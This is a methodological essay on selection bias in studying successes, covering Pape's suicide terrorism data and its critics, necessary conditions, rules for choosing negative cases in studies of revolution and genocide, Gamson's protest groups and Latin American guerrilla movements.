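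Pape mentioned that there were 4,155 terrorist attacks of all kinds in the period. Of these, 3,967 were not suicide attacks, and he had no data on how many of them were responses to occupation. Ashworth and colleagues therefore calculated the attributable risk under the two most extreme assumptions.

| Assumption about the other 3,967 attacks | Suicide share of occupation-related attacks | Suicide share of the rest | Attributable risk |
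|---|---|---|---|
| All were responses to occupation | 178 of 4,145 (4.3%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | −0.957 |
| None were | 178 of 178 (100%) | 10 of 3,977 (0.3%) | 0.997 |

The article prints the upper bound as 0.944, which its formula gives if 188 is entered instead of 178 for the occupation-related attacks. The correct figure, 178, makes the range slightly wider, which strengthens the article's argument. Pape's data were compatible with almost any effect of occupation, from making suicide tactics far more likely to making them far less likely. The bounds for religious extremism, which Pape had rejected as an explanation, ran from about −0.97 to 0.98.

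These bounds are deliberately extreme, and a little outside knowledge narrows them considerably. The association is positive as long as fewer than 94.7% of the other attacks were responses to occupation. That seems very likely, since Pape's own examples of ordinary terrorism include the Red Brigades in Italy and the FARC guerrillas in Colombia, neither of which was trying to expel a foreign army. If half of the other attacks were responses to occupation, 8.2% of occupation-related attacks would have been suicide attacks, against 0.5% of the rest, a ratio of about 16 to 1. If 90% were, the ratio would be only about 2 to 1. So Pape was probably right about the direction of the association, but the evidence for this comes from attacks he left out, and the strength of the association depends almost entirely on them.

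Ashworth and colleagues added that even data on all 4,155 attacks would not explain why groups turn to terrorism, because every case would still be an act of terrorism. An explanation would require data on groups with similar grievances that did not use terror.

Pape answered in *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) that the accusation was "simply wrong". He wrote that he had the complete universe of suicide attacks, not a sample, so worries about biased samples should carry little weight. His critics wanted him to study every imaginable occasion on which someone might have made a suicide attack. He also referred them to his later book, which discussed what makes suicide campaigns more or less likely. He described occupation as a necessary condition for suicide terrorism.

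If Pape's 188 cases are all the suicide attacks there were, they can't misrepresent suicide attacks in general. But the ten winners among the thousand bids for power are also a complete set, and studying them can't show whether the losers had orators. Pape's complaint about imaginable occasions has more force, because it is hard to say which non-events belong in the comparison. But however hard that is to decide, the numbers for the non-events are still missing.

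In a rejoinder, Ashworth and colleagues rewrote a paragraph of Pape's reply with some of the nouns changed. In their version, a medical examiner reports that all 16 people who died in a small city last week drank water. If drinking it were a coin flip, this would happen less than once in 55,000 trials, so water would seem to be linked to death, even though the people who survived drank it too.

They also doubted that occupation was necessary, and tested the idea by asking what Pape's method would have shown if he had used it in 1986. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, had carried out every suicide attack since 1980 except one by an unidentified group in Beirut. A researcher with data on every attack would have concluded that only Shia extremists used the tactic, but the Tamil Tigers made their first suicide attack in 1987.

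In the view of Pape's critics, later attacks had shown that occupation by a democracy was also not necessary for suicide terrorism. In July 2003 three men attacked a Shia mosque in Quetta, Pakistan, and that December a suicide bomber tried to kill the country's president. A terrorism database listed 48 more suicide attacks in Pakistan after 2003. Pakistan was not a democracy, and the attackers did not belong to a nation under foreign democratic occupation. Pape had counted the attack on the president as part of other campaigns, so the disagreement was partly about how to classify that attack.

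Even if occupation were a necessary condition for suicide attacks, that would not have justified Pape's policy advice. Suicide attacks would never happen without an occupation, but we still would not know how often they happen with one. Ashworth and colleagues compared this to leaving the house, which is a necessary condition for being hit by a bus but which few people avoid for that reason.

### Possibility and necessity

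The Tamil Tigers' first suicide attack also shows that a single case can refute a claim that something never happens. The attack, in 1987, disproved the claim that secular groups would never use the tactic, regardless of how many such groups refrained. This kind of argument is often called an existence proof. Selecting only successes does not weaken it, because it does not depend on how common the outcome is. Writers on AI use arguments of this kind when they cite people who talked their way to power.

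An existence proof shows only that an outcome is possible under the conditions of that case. A persuasive leader who took over a state proves that a persuasive leader can do so. The case does not prove that persuasion caused the takeover, since the leader may also have had an army, or that the same thing could happen under different conditions. It also sets almost no limit on the probability of success. One success in 1,000 bids for power is compatible with a success rate of 0.1%, and if nobody knows how many bids there were, the rate could be lower still.

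Successes can also refute a claim of necessity. The claim that oratory is necessary for winning power can be refuted only by a winner who lacked an orator. In the thousand bids, 9 of the 10 winners had an orator and the tenth did not, so oratory was not necessary. The 990 losers are irrelevant to that claim, but they would matter for the claim that oratory is sufficient, which a single losing bid with an orator would refute.

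The political scientist Douglas Dion used this point to defend small studies in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (1998). He argued that the warning against selecting on the dependent variable does not apply to a researcher testing for necessary conditions. Choosing only successes is then the efficient design, and a few can be strong evidence.

Dion's argument uses Bayes' rule. Suppose that a researcher begins by thinking it equally likely that a condition is necessary and that it is not. If it is necessary, every success will have it. If it is not, suppose that half of successes would have it anyway. The researcher examines five successes and finds the condition in all five. The chance of that result is 1 if the condition is necessary and ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 32, if it is not. The probability that it is necessary is therefore

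1 ÷ (1 + 1/32) = 32/33, or about 97%.

Five cases are far too few to estimate a slope, but here they raise the probability that the condition is necessary from 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. If one of the five had lacked the condition, that probability would have dropped to zero.

The weak point is the assumption that half of successes would have the condition anyway, which corresponds to the coin flip in the story about beverage X. The result changes quickly if the condition is more common than that.

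| Share of successes that would have the condition even if it were not necessary | Probability of necessity after five out of five | Successes needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 90% | 63% | 28 |
| 99% | 51% | 293 |

For a condition that every human being meets, such as drinking water, studying successes leaves the probability at 50%. The second row resembles the thousand bids. A researcher who picked five of the ten winners at random would have an even chance of missing the one exception and reporting that every winner studied had a gifted speaker.

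The conclusion also depends on the starting probability that a condition is necessary. An even chance is reasonable if a theory singled out the condition in advance, but many claims about successful movements come from reading several histories and noting whatever they have in common. A historian might notice hundreds of things this way, most of them unnecessary for success. An unnecessary condition that is present in half of successes has about a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all five cases by luck. If the starting probability is 1%, five out of five raises it to only about 24%. The historian would do better to find the pattern in some successes and test it on others.

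A researcher who will not accept exceptions can also defend the claim that a condition is necessary by redefining the condition. Pape needed to count al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States as responses to occupation, and he did so because al-Qaeda regarded the governments of the Arabian peninsula as a form of American occupation. That may be a fair account of what the attackers believed, but if occupation includes any foreign influence that a violent group resents, hardly any attack could count against the claim. Dion's calculation works only if the researcher defines the condition before looking at the cases.

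### When a necessary condition is trivial

Some necessary conditions explain nothing because they are present whether or not the outcome occurs. Methodologists call these conditions trivial. For example, every country that had a revolution had a population, but so did every country that didn't have one.

A less obvious example comes from *Fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis of implementation outcomes*, a study of a mental healthcare trial in South African clinics that looked for conditions necessary for patients' depression scores to fall. The method scores each condition for consistency, roughly the share of successes that had it, and treats anything above 0.90 as necessary. The two conditions that passed were a high level of stigma in the clinic, at 0.94, and a lack of clinical communication skills, at 0.98.

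Taken at face value, the result would mean that patients improve only where staff communicate badly. The researchers concluded that both conditions were probably trivial, since most clinics had them whether or not their patients improved. They based this on a second score, coverage, which is roughly the share of cases with the condition that also had the outcome. Coverage for stigma was 0.36.

When success is rare, low coverage is an imperfect sign that a condition is trivial. Suppose that all ten successful bids among the thousand had the army's support, as did 90 of the 990 failures. Coverage would be only 10%, because 10 of the 100 bids with army support succeeded. Yet army support would be far from trivial, because 900 of the failures lacked it. The share of failures that lacked the condition is a better measure of triviality.

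To tell whether a trait distinguishes successes from failures, researchers need to know whether the failures had it too. Sometimes general knowledge is enough. If a study found that everyone who died had drunk water, readers would already know that living people drink it as well. General knowledge is less help with whether failed revolutionary movements had gifted speakers, newspapers or foreign money, because most people have never heard of those movements.

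### Evidence from inside a case

Historians who study one revolution read letters, minutes and police reports to find out who did what, in what order and why. They seldom argue by counting shared traits. Collier, Mahoney and Jason Seawright argued in *Claiming Too Much* (2004) that methodologists had been wrong to treat such case studies as regressions with very few cases. Regression is used to infer causes by comparing cases, so choosing the wrong cases distorts the results. Within-case evidence comes from the sequence of events in a single case, so it is not affected when selection flattens the slope across cases.

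William Sewell's *Historical Events as Transformations of Structures* (1996) explains how the French National Assembly came to welcome the storming of the Bastille in July 1789. Deputies at first treated the news as a disaster. After the king pulled his troops back, they saw that the attack had strengthened their position and began to describe it as a legitimate rising of the people. If the king had withdrawn his troops before the attack, they would have had little reason to welcome it. Sewell could argue this from the timing of events and from what the deputies said at each stage. He did not need to compare France with a country that had no revolution, and choosing France because it had one does not affect his argument.

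Charles Ragin defended the study of successes on related grounds. In *The Comparative Method* (1987) he assumed that the same outcome can come about in several ways, and he looked for the combinations of conditions that produce it. The average effect of a single cause is not very interesting for this purpose. Researchers can study successes closely to find out how many kinds there are and what each kind requires. This also helps them define the outcome properly before they look for cases where it was absent. Collier and Mahoney similarly wrote that close study of one or two cases may be more productive than a broad comparison if little is known about the outcome.

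These are good reasons not to dismiss a study merely because all its cases succeeded. But they defend only claims about what happened in the cases studied, and authors and readers usually want broader conclusions. In their 1996 article, Collier and Mahoney had themselves denied that within-case analysis could overcome selection bias. Cases with extreme outcomes tend to be ones where several unusual causes came together. Even if a historian describes those causes perfectly, their relative importance in these cases may be a poor guide to other places. This objection is compatible with the later argument if the two concern different questions. Within-case evidence can show that a speech helped one party to power, even though the party was chosen for study because it won, but it can't show how much speeches usually help.

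Even causal claims about a single case depend on knowledge of other cases. Suppose a party's membership doubled in the three months after its leader's speaking tour. That looks like good evidence that the tour worked, especially if new members wrote that a speech had persuaded them to join. The evidence is much weaker if a rival party's membership also doubled in those months without a tour. To judge what would have happened otherwise, a historian needs some idea of how parties usually grow, and one who has studied only successful parties will overestimate how often rapid growth follows a speech.

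A winning party's archives might show that speeches drew crowds, crowds brought in members, and members gave money. If a failed party's archives showed the same sequence, oratory would still have built the winning movement, but something else would explain why it won and the other lost. A historian who had read only the winner's papers could describe every step accurately and still not know why the movement won.

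Pape's work also contains within-case evidence, and the defence applies to part of it. He reported that leaders of terrorist groups consistently credited suicide attacks with winning concessions, and that officials in the target governments often agreed. In every campaign he listed except the Kurdish one in Turkey, the group made more gains for its cause after it turned to suicide attacks than before. This evidence helps explain what the groups wanted and why they kept using the tactic, and it doesn't depend on what happened elsewhere. Ashworth and colleagues accepted that Pape's data had helped undermine stereotypes about suicide terrorists.

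The warning about occupying more countries, by contrast, requires knowing how often occupations lead to suicide attacks. Pape's book included a list of occupations, but Ashworth and colleagues found that it left out Germany, Japan and South Korea, where American troops had been stationed for the whole period. If the American presence in Saudi Arabia counts as an occupation, it is hard to see why the presence in these countries should not. None of the three had a suicide campaign against those troops, and evidence from Lebanon or Sri Lanka, however detailed, could not show why.

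## Which failures should be compared with the successes?

A researcher who studies failures as well as successes has far too many to choose from, because almost every country in almost every year has had no revolution. One dataset on coups covers 200 countries from 1968 to 2003, or as many as 7,200 country-years, and social revolutions broke out in only a handful of them. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, observed that there was certainly no social revolution in the United States in 1900, Canada in 1890 or Australia in 1950. Skocpol considered none of these cases, and few historians would say she should have.

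Mahoney and Goertz proposed that researchers should use only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. This rule works well for excluding cases in which the outcome was clearly impossible, but it can also give researchers too much freedom to choose their evidence.

### The ravens paradox

It is surprisingly hard to say why the United States in 1900 is irrelevant. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel considered the claim that all ravens are black. A black raven supports this claim. But the claim is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", which a yellow pencil supports, so it seems that someone could learn about ravens by looking at pencils.

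A scholar might argue that a country always has a revolution if its elite splits and its villages are free to revolt. This is equivalent to saying that every country without a revolution lacks at least one of those conditions. The United States in 1900 had no revolution and lacked both conditions, so it seems to support the theory, as do thousands of other peaceful country-years.

A common answer is that such cases support the theory, but only very slightly. Suppose that, if the theory is false, half of the countries with both conditions have no revolution, and that these make up 10 of the 10,000 non-revolutions. If a researcher picks a country with both conditions and finds that it had a revolution, the odds in favour of the theory double, because the chance of that result is 1 if the theory is true and ½ if it is false. Picking a non-revolution at random and finding that it lacked at least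 one of the conditions raises the odds by only about 0.1%, because the chance of that result is 1 if the theory is true and still 0.999 if it is false. The researcher needs to know whether the 10,000 non-revolutions include those 10 countries, and the quickest way to find out is to look for countries with both conditions.

Mahoney and Goertz (2006) ranked negative cases similarly in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, for a theory in which two causes together produce the outcome.

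| Causes present | What a case without the outcome shows |
|---|---|
| Both | It counts against the theory |
| One | That cause is not enough by itself |
| Neither | Very little |

Cases with neither cause are usually the most numerous. They are also so ill-defined that picking a few for close study is hard, and historians almost never try.

Jason Seawright argued in 2002 against leaving these cases out. He held that every case in a properly defined population bears on whether a cause is sufficient, and he showed that using all of them can greatly increase statistical confidence. In *Exercises for Large-N Qualitative Analysis (LNQA)*, a collection of teaching problems with answers, Goertz (2022) describes Kevin Clarke's reply that the same procedure could confirm that most ravens are white by counting yellow pencils and blue books. Seawright is right that such cases provide some evidence.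 But his argument assumes that someone has already decided which cases belong in the population, and historians of revolution need help making that decision.

### The two rules

Mahoney and Goertz turned the possibility principle into two rules for choosing negative cases. Under the Rule of Inclusion, a case is relevant if at least one cause in the theory has a value that favours the outcome. Under the Rule of Exclusion, which overrides the first rule, a case is irrelevant if it has a feature already known to make the outcome impossible. Neither rule removes a positive case, since an outcome that happened was possible.

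In Skocpol's theory, revolutions have three main causes: foreign pressure, landlords who can block reform, and villages that can organise a revolt. Prussia around 1800 and Japan in the late nineteenth century are relevant comparisons because both were under serious foreign threat, even though their elites stayed united. England in the 1640s is relevant because its elite did split.

The Rule of Exclusion removes none of the three, since nothing in Skocpol's account suggests that a social revolution was impossible in any of them. The Rule of Inclusion already leaves out the United States in 1900, because none of her causes was present there. No foreign power seriously threatened the country, and it had neither a landed class that shared control of peasants with the state nor peasant villages of the kind Skocpol meant.

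The Rule of Exclusion matters more in Barbara Harff's work on genocide, which Goertz uses as an example. Harff found that 36 of 37 genocides took place during or just after a political upheaval such as a civil war or the collapse of a regime, so she left out countries without one. In a test of whether ethnic divisions lead to genocide, Canada would be relevant under the Rule of Inclusion because it has ethnic divisions, but the Rule of Exclusion removes it because it has had no political upheaval.

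The rules also help with the dispute over Geddes's nine Latin American countries. If she was right about their landlords and villages, two of Skocpol's three causes were present in periods without a defeat, and all three were present in the seven defeats not followed by revolution. All these periods are therefore relevant negative cases. The possibility principle gives no reason to exclude the revolutions in Mexico and Bolivia. Skocpol could exclude them only with a scope condition, and Goertz says the same about her exclusion of the Cuban revolution of 1959.

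Researchers sometimes confuse scope conditions with the Rule of Exclusion. Many studies of the welfare state cover only rich countries and describe this as a limit on the scope of their theories. Goertz points out that the excluded countries are all negative cases, and that the real reason for excluding them is that poverty prevents a welfare state from developing. That claim about poverty needs evidence, but calling it a scope condition can make it look like a mere choice of subject.

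### How impossible cases distort the figures

Including cases in which a revolution was impossible can make a weak cause look very strong. Suppose historians identify 40 cases in which a revolution was possible, and 20 of them had some trait, such as a recent defeat in war. Suppose there are also 5,000 country-years in which a revolution was impossible, none of them with the trait.

| | Revolution | No revolution | Share with a revolution |
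|---|---|---|---|
| Trait present | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| Trait absent, revolution possible | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Trait absent, revolution impossible | 0 | 5,000 | 0% |
| Trait absent, all cases | 4 | 5,016 | 0.08% |

Revolution was 1.5 times as likely with the trait as without it among the 40 possible cases, but about 376 times as likely in the full set.

Counting all 5,040 cases instead of only the 40 possible ones can even make the trait look almost sufficient for revolution. Only the 14 cases that had the trait but no revolution contradict the claim that it always brings revolution, so the claim fits 26 of the 40 possible cases (65%) but 5,026 of all 5,040 cases (99.7%). Yet 70% of the cases with the trait had no revolution.

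Fuzzy-set analysis, a method Charles Ragin developed, scores causes and outcomes from 0 to 1. A case supports the claim that a cause is sufficient for an outcome if its score on the cause is no higher than its score on the outcome. Ragin noticed that even a case scoring 0 on both passes this test.

Impossible cases can also hide a real cause if many of them have it. Suppose that 2,500 of the 5,000 impossible cases had the trait. The revolution rate would then be 0.24% with the trait and 0.16% without it. The gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to less than 0.1, though the rate with the trait would still be 1.5 times the rate without it. In the same way, adding many peaceful, ethnically divided countries like Canada to a study of genocide could make ethnic divisions look harmless.

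*Appendix F*, from a book on state intervention motivated by economic nationalism and geopolitical competition, considers only the second kind of distortion. It argues that irrelevant cases merely make a researcher's job harder, and that if a relationship still appears, the true one may be even stronger. This argument holds only when the irrelevant cases hide the relationship, but in the table they create most of it.

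### Using a theory to choose its own test

Under the Rule of Inclusion, researchers choose negative cases by looking at the causes in the theory they want to test. The statistician David Freedman criticised this rule. If a theory has only one cause, every negative case a researcher keeps will have that cause. In the example of 40 possible cases, the rule would remove the 16 that had neither the trait nor a revolution. The four revolutions without the trait would remain, so the chance of revolution would appear to be 100% without the trait and 30% with it, and a trait that made revolution slightly more likely would appear to make it less likely.

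Goertz replies that the rule is for theories with several causes, where it excludes only the negative cases that have none of the causes. This answers Freedman only if the researcher compares the right cases. Suppose that foreign threats and free villages have no effect on revolution, and that 40 revolutions and 100 non-revolutions are each divided equally among the four possible combinations of the two.

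| | Revolution rate with a threat | Revolution rate without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| All 140 cases | 20 of 70 (29%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| After dropping the 25 non-revolutions with neither cause | 20 of 70 (29%) | 20 of 45 (44%) |
| Only cases with free villages | 10 of 35 (29%) | 10 of 35 (29%) |

If a researcher drops the 25 non-revolutions and simply counts threats among the remaining cases, foreign threats will seem to prevent revolution. This error disappears if the researcher compares threatened and unthreatened countries that all had free villages, because the selection rule removed none of those countries. Skocpol's comparison of Prussia and Japan with France, all of them under threat, worked in a similar way.

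Ragin suggested a theory for which the Rule of Inclusion fails completely, in which any one of four causes is enough to produce a revolution. If that theory is true, the non-revolutions are exactly the cases with none of the four causes, and the rule excludes all of them. Goertz accepts the logic but says that such theories are extremely rare in comparative research. Most writers on revolution claim that several conditions have to occur together, so Ragin's example limits the rule more than it justifies abandoning it.

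A more practical difficulty is that a case's relevance depends on how a researcher lists the causes. One could summarise Skocpol's theory with only two, a split elite and free villages, and treat foreign threat as something that helps to split the elite. Prussia's elite stayed united around 1800. If landlords controlled its villages as closely then as they did in 1848, Prussia had neither cause and would be irrelevant under this version, even though Skocpol used it to show that a threatened state could escape revolution.

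Researchers with different theories will also choose different negative cases. John Foran and Jeff Goodwin both studied social revolutions, and each used only negative cases in which at least one of the main causes in his theory was present. If two such studies reach different conclusions, a reader can't easily tell whether the difference comes from the theories or the cases.

One solution is to define the population by something that people on both sides of an argument can identify before they know the outcome. Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet did this in a study of local opposition to energy projects in the United States. They began with 49 proposed projects that had completed a final environmental impact statement between 2004 and 2007. They drew 20 at random, dropped three because local newspaper records were too hard to get, and added three from California that they had already researched.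 Every community in the study faced a project that might have provoked a movement, whether or not one appeared. The sample was not perfectly random, but it is hard to argue that McAdam and Boudet chose quiet communities to suit a theory about protest.

For revolutions, the nearest equivalent is Charles Tilly's distinction between revolutionary situations and revolutionary outcomes. In a revolutionary situation, rival groups with serious support each claim the right to rule. The outcome is revolutionary if power changes hands. Goertz suggests using situations that did not end in revolution as negative cases. Comparing them with successful revolutions would show why some challengers win and others lose, but not why so many countries never have a serious challenger, because those countries would not be in the study.

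Richard Fox and Jennifer Lawless faced that problem in their research on who runs for office in the United States. Studying only declared candidates would have missed everyone who had thought about running and decided against it, so they surveyed 6,800 people in law, business, education and political activism, the backgrounds that produce the highest proportion of candidates. This includes some of the capable people who never ran. But because the choice of fields is based on earlier candidates, it would still miss potential candidates from unusual backgrounds.

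### Impossible, or only unprecedented?

Some outcomes are impossible. A European state can't sign a treaty that is open only to Latin American countries, so its failure to sign isn't evidence of its attitude to the treaty. Historians of revolution seldom have such a clear rule. They usually call an outcome impossible because it has never, or almost never, happened under certain conditions.

One of the 37 genocides in Harff's figures was an exception, because it took place without a recent upheaval. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way also found an exception when they studied nuclear weapons. Every country that acquired them was above a certain level of industrial capacity, except Pakistan. Someone who had used that level to decide which countries could build a bomb would have left Pakistan out until it succeeded. Likewise, a researcher who had concluded in 1986 that only Shia extremists carried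 out suicide attacks could have declared the Tamil Tigers irrelevant.

Mahoney and Goertz partly protect against this by keeping every positive case. If the outcome occurs in a case that the Rule of Exclusion classes as impossible, the researcher has to admit that the rule was wrong. But keeping the exception while dropping similar negative cases creates another problem. A study of genocide would keep the one genocide that happened without an upheaval and drop all the countries that had neither. Genocide would then seem certain wherever there was no upheaval.

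Many studies of war avoid this inconsistency by applying the same test to positive and negative cases. They examine only "politically relevant" pairs of countries, those that share a border or include a major power. A war between two distant minor powers is therefore excluded, along with the many such pairs that stayed at peace. This keeps the rates consistent, but a researcher may never notice that a supposedly impossible war took place. It would be better to keep the same test but list the excluded positive cases separately, so that readers can see how often the test failed.

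The evidence for excluding a case should also come from outside the cases under study. A historian who leaves out rich democracies only because none has had a revolution is assuming, without testing it, that revolution is impossible there. A better reason would be an explanation of how elections or wealth prevent revolution, supported by other evidence.

### Causes that come in degrees

The two rules are simplest to apply when every cause is either present or absent. But foreign pressure can be mild or severe, and a village can have more or less freedom from its landlord. When a cause is scored from 0 to 1, Mahoney and Goertz suggested treating it as present above a cutoff, often 0.5. A researcher could lower the cutoff if it would exclude too many cases. Goertz suspects that historians usually set it much higher than 0.5.

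*Appendix F* objects that any such cutoff is a subjective choice. It reports that setting the cutoff at each cause's median, and then at its average, excluded only a negligible number of cases, and it explains that the book had already limited its population by economic sector and size. The rule itself may be another reason. A case stays in if it is above the cutoff on any one cause, so a theory with a long list of causes can make almost every case relevant. With two unrelated causes, a quarter of cases fall below the median on both, but with five, only about 3% fall below it on all of them.

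The book then used the cutoffs more helpfully, to look for negative cases where a positive outcome had been most likely. Its author picked four at random from those with high levels of economic nationalism or geopolitical competition. This suits a probabilistic theory, because a case where the outcome was likely but didn't occur is more informative than one where it was barely possible. Four such cases can't refute the theory, though, because even likely outcomes sometimes don't occur.

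Statisticians can also avoid a strict division between possible and impossible cases. Michael Findley and Tze Kwang Teo studied why outside countries intervene in wars. Their model had one equation for whether a country would ever intervene and another for when and on which side. Distant minor powers stayed in the data, but the model could treat many of them as very unlikely to intervene. Goertz warns that if the same factor appears in both equations, its total effect can be hard to work out. Such a model also needs many cases, and there have been few social revolutions.

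A simpler remedy is to report results for more than one population. In a 2019 study of mass killing, Hong and Kim followed Harff in using only years of serious political upheaval, then repeated the analysis with all available country-years from 1955 to 2010. The results were similar, so a reader who disagrees with Harff's rule can still accept them.

Sometimes the choice of comparison cases changes the result. Political scientists have long debated whether American presidents use military force to distract voters from problems at home. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job treated every three-month period as a chance to use force, and found that domestic politics mattered. James Meernik looked only at specific opportunities to use force, and found no such effect. Neither choice is obviously wrong, so someone who read only one of the studies would be too confident in its result. Meernik's method would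 miss cases where domestic trouble led a president to create an opportunity, which might happen, but the effect in the quarterly data might come from periods when there was no real decision to make.

### Matched cases and other failures

A researcher who has found the relevant negative cases may still have too many to study closely. One traditional solution, Mill's method of difference, is to pair each success with a failure that resembles it in every important respect but one. When data on many cases exist, *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring 2008) recommends using standard statistical techniques to make the choice more systematic.

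If a successful movement is matched with a failed one that had similar money, members and opponents, those factors are unlikely to explain why only one of them won. But Mill himself doubted that two nations could ever differ in only one respect, and Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, points out that a suitable match is often unavailable. A researcher who insists on one may end up studying only the successes that have a close match.

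Mikkelsen argues that unmatched failures are useful too, provided the researcher has an idea of how the successes came about. Mikkelsen's example is Sabina Avdagic's study of why some European governments in the 1990s negotiated social pacts, which are broad economic agreements with unions and employers. According to Avdagic, Italy needed to meet the European Union's criteria for monetary union, had a weak government, and had unions that were centralised enough to carry out a pact but not enough to make the adjustments alone. Sweden also fell short of the criteria, but its unions lacked that intermediate degree of centralisation, and it had no pact. Mikkelsen chose Sweden for close study because it was typical of the countries without a pact, not because it closely matched Italy.

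Studying such a country can show whether the supposed mechanism also operated there. If Swedish politicians had gone through the same steps as the Italians and still reached no pact, those steps would not be enough to explain Italy's pact. The historian who had read only a winning party's archives could not make this check. It requires a failed party with good enough records, though that party need not be identical to the winner.

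Ragin's approach gives another reason to study failures individually. Researchers who use his methods do not assume that the causes of an outcome's absence are the reverse of the causes of the outcome. A country may escape revolution because its rulers make concessions, because its army crushes the rebels, or because nobody organises a rebellion. Coding all these cases as "no revolution" groups them together. If concessions prevented most of the revolutions in one group of countries and soldiers prevented most of them in another, an average across both groups could badly mislead someone trying to predict what would happen in either.

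## What have studies found when they included the failures?

Including the failures has changed several well-known conclusions. American protest groups that set out to replace their opponents almost never succeeded, and nearly all the Latin American guerrillas who followed Cuba's example lost. Nonviolent campaigns against governments had about twice the success rate of violent ones, but a study of only the successes would miss this because it would include roughly as many of each. Researchers still disagree about why some challengers succeed, but they know much more about how often different kinds succeed. They have also found ways to get most of the benefit of including failures without studying every one.

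### Gamson's 53 protest groups

The sociologist William Gamson was one of the first to choose movements without regard to how they ended. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. He selected them at random from hundreds, according to Fuller's *What Works?* (2005). To qualify, a group had to be trying to mobilise unorganised people against an opponent outside their own ranks.

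Gamson measured success by whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative, and by whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages.

| Outcome | Accepted? | New advantages? | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Pre-emption | No | Yes | 6 |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | 5 |
| Collapse | No | No | 22 |

Of the 53 groups Gamson studied, 26 (49%) won new advantages. He was arguing against the pluralist view of American politics, which held that the system was open to any group willing to organise and bargain moderately. Six of the eight groups that used violence won new advantages, as did 20 of the 38 that neither used violence nor suffered it. None of the seven that suffered violence without using it won any. Gamson thought groups tended to use violence when they were already strong, so he did not conclude that it works by itself. The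 numbers are also very small. If two more of the violent groups had failed, their success rate would have been 50%, slightly below the 53% for groups that neither used nor suffered violence.

The difference between groups with different goals was much larger. Only 1 of the 16 groups that wanted to displace their opponents won new advantages, compared with 25 of the other 37. Those 16 groups are the closest cases in Gamson's sample to bids for power. Fuller contrasts early labour organisations that wanted workers to take over companies, which failed, with unions that asked employers for concessions, which had some success.

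Gamson also found that centralised, bureaucratic and undivided groups did better, and he considered this one of his main results. In 1980 the sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data, which Gamson had printed in the book, and found that organisation and tactics had no effect.

A simple table comparing success rates by organisation could mislead. Suppose, as an invented example, that 12 of the 16 displacement groups and 12 of the other 37 were loosely organised, and that organisation made no difference among groups with the same kind of goal. About 37% of the loosely organised groups would then succeed, compared with 59% of the tightly organised ones. Organisation would seem to help only because the displacement groups, which had little chance of success, were more often loosely organised.

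Goldstone also tested whether well-organised groups won sooner, as they should have if organisation helped. In his statistical model, the timing of success did not depend on organisation or tactics. He argued that broad national crises mattered far more. Gamson had also found that political crises seemed to affect outcomes, so the two disagreed mainly about what else affected them.

*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) reports that other reanalyses mostly supported Gamson's findings. Frey and colleagues (1992) analyzed Gamson's original sample, a version with Goldstone's changes and a version with their own. They found that groups did better if they avoided internal splits and did not try to displace their opponents. *The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley 1979) also found that displacement goals usually led to failure and that groups with many strong allies did better, but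 that violence did little to help predict the outcome. Giugni still counts this study as support for Gamson on disruptive tactics, because it found that a willingness to use sanctions helped. The two findings are compatible because sanctions can be nonviolent, such as strikes or boycotts.

Random sampling did not solve every problem. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, lists the main criticisms, including that trade unions made up a large part of the sample and that one group's success may have depended on another's. Even when researchers count the defeats, results can differ between countries. Violent strikes were less successful than peaceful ones in Italy between 1878 and 1903, but in France violence was associated with success. These results are consistent with Giugni's conclusion that tactics that work in one political setting may fail in another.

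### Guerrillas after Cuba

Fidel Castro landed in Cuba in December 1956 with about 80 men, and a little over two years later he controlled the country. Che Guevara, who had fought beside him, drew general lessons from the victory in *Guerrilla Warfare* (1960). He argued that a small armed force could defeat an army and that rebels did not have to wait for the right conditions, because the uprising could create them. During the 1960s, guerrillas in much of Latin America tried to do the same, including Guevara, who died in Bolivia in 1967.

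Wickham-Crowley compared the winners with the losers in *Guerrillas and Revolution in Latin America* (1992), which covers the region's guerrilla movements from 1956 onwards. Only two took power, in Cuba in 1959 and in Nicaragua in 1979. Using Ragin's method of looking for combinations of conditions, he found five that both victories shared:

- guerrillas made an attempt
- peasants supported them
- they were militarily strong
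- the government was a personal dictatorship that had alienated much of society
- the United States withdrew its support from that government

No losing movement had all five. In El Salvador in the 1980s, the guerrillas had strong peasant support and a powerful army. But they faced a military establishment and later an elected president, not one ruling family, and American aid to the government continued. In Venezuela in the 1960s, guerrillas with some peasant support fought an elected government and lost.

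The defeats suggest that the kind of government the guerrillas faced mattered at least as much as their courage and skill, which anyone who had studied only Cuba could reasonably have credited for the victory there. Guevara had seen part of this. He warned in his book that a guerrilla uprising could not succeed against a government that had come to power by some form of popular vote and kept up an appearance of legality.

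The evidence for Wickham-Crowley's five conditions is weaker than it looks. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and with only two victories to explain, other lists of conditions might fit just as well. The last condition may also be partly a result of the guerrillas' success. The United States stopped sending arms to the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista in March 1958, when the rebels had survived for more than a year. A foreign power has good reason to abandon an ally who seems likely to lose.

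### Revolutions in the city

For *The Revolutionary City* (2022), the political scientist Mark Beissinger assembled a much larger population of 345 revolutionary episodes, both successful and unsuccessful, from around the world between 1900 and 2014. In each, at least 1,000 civilians took part in an attempt to overthrow the government.

Most of the famous theories were based on a few social revolutions in which peasants played a large part. Beissinger found that over the twentieth century revolutions moved into the cities and their aims changed. More and more episodes were attempts by large crowds in a capital to remove a corrupt or repressive ruler, with no plan to transform the class structure. Skocpol's definition of revolution would exclude most of these even when they succeeded.

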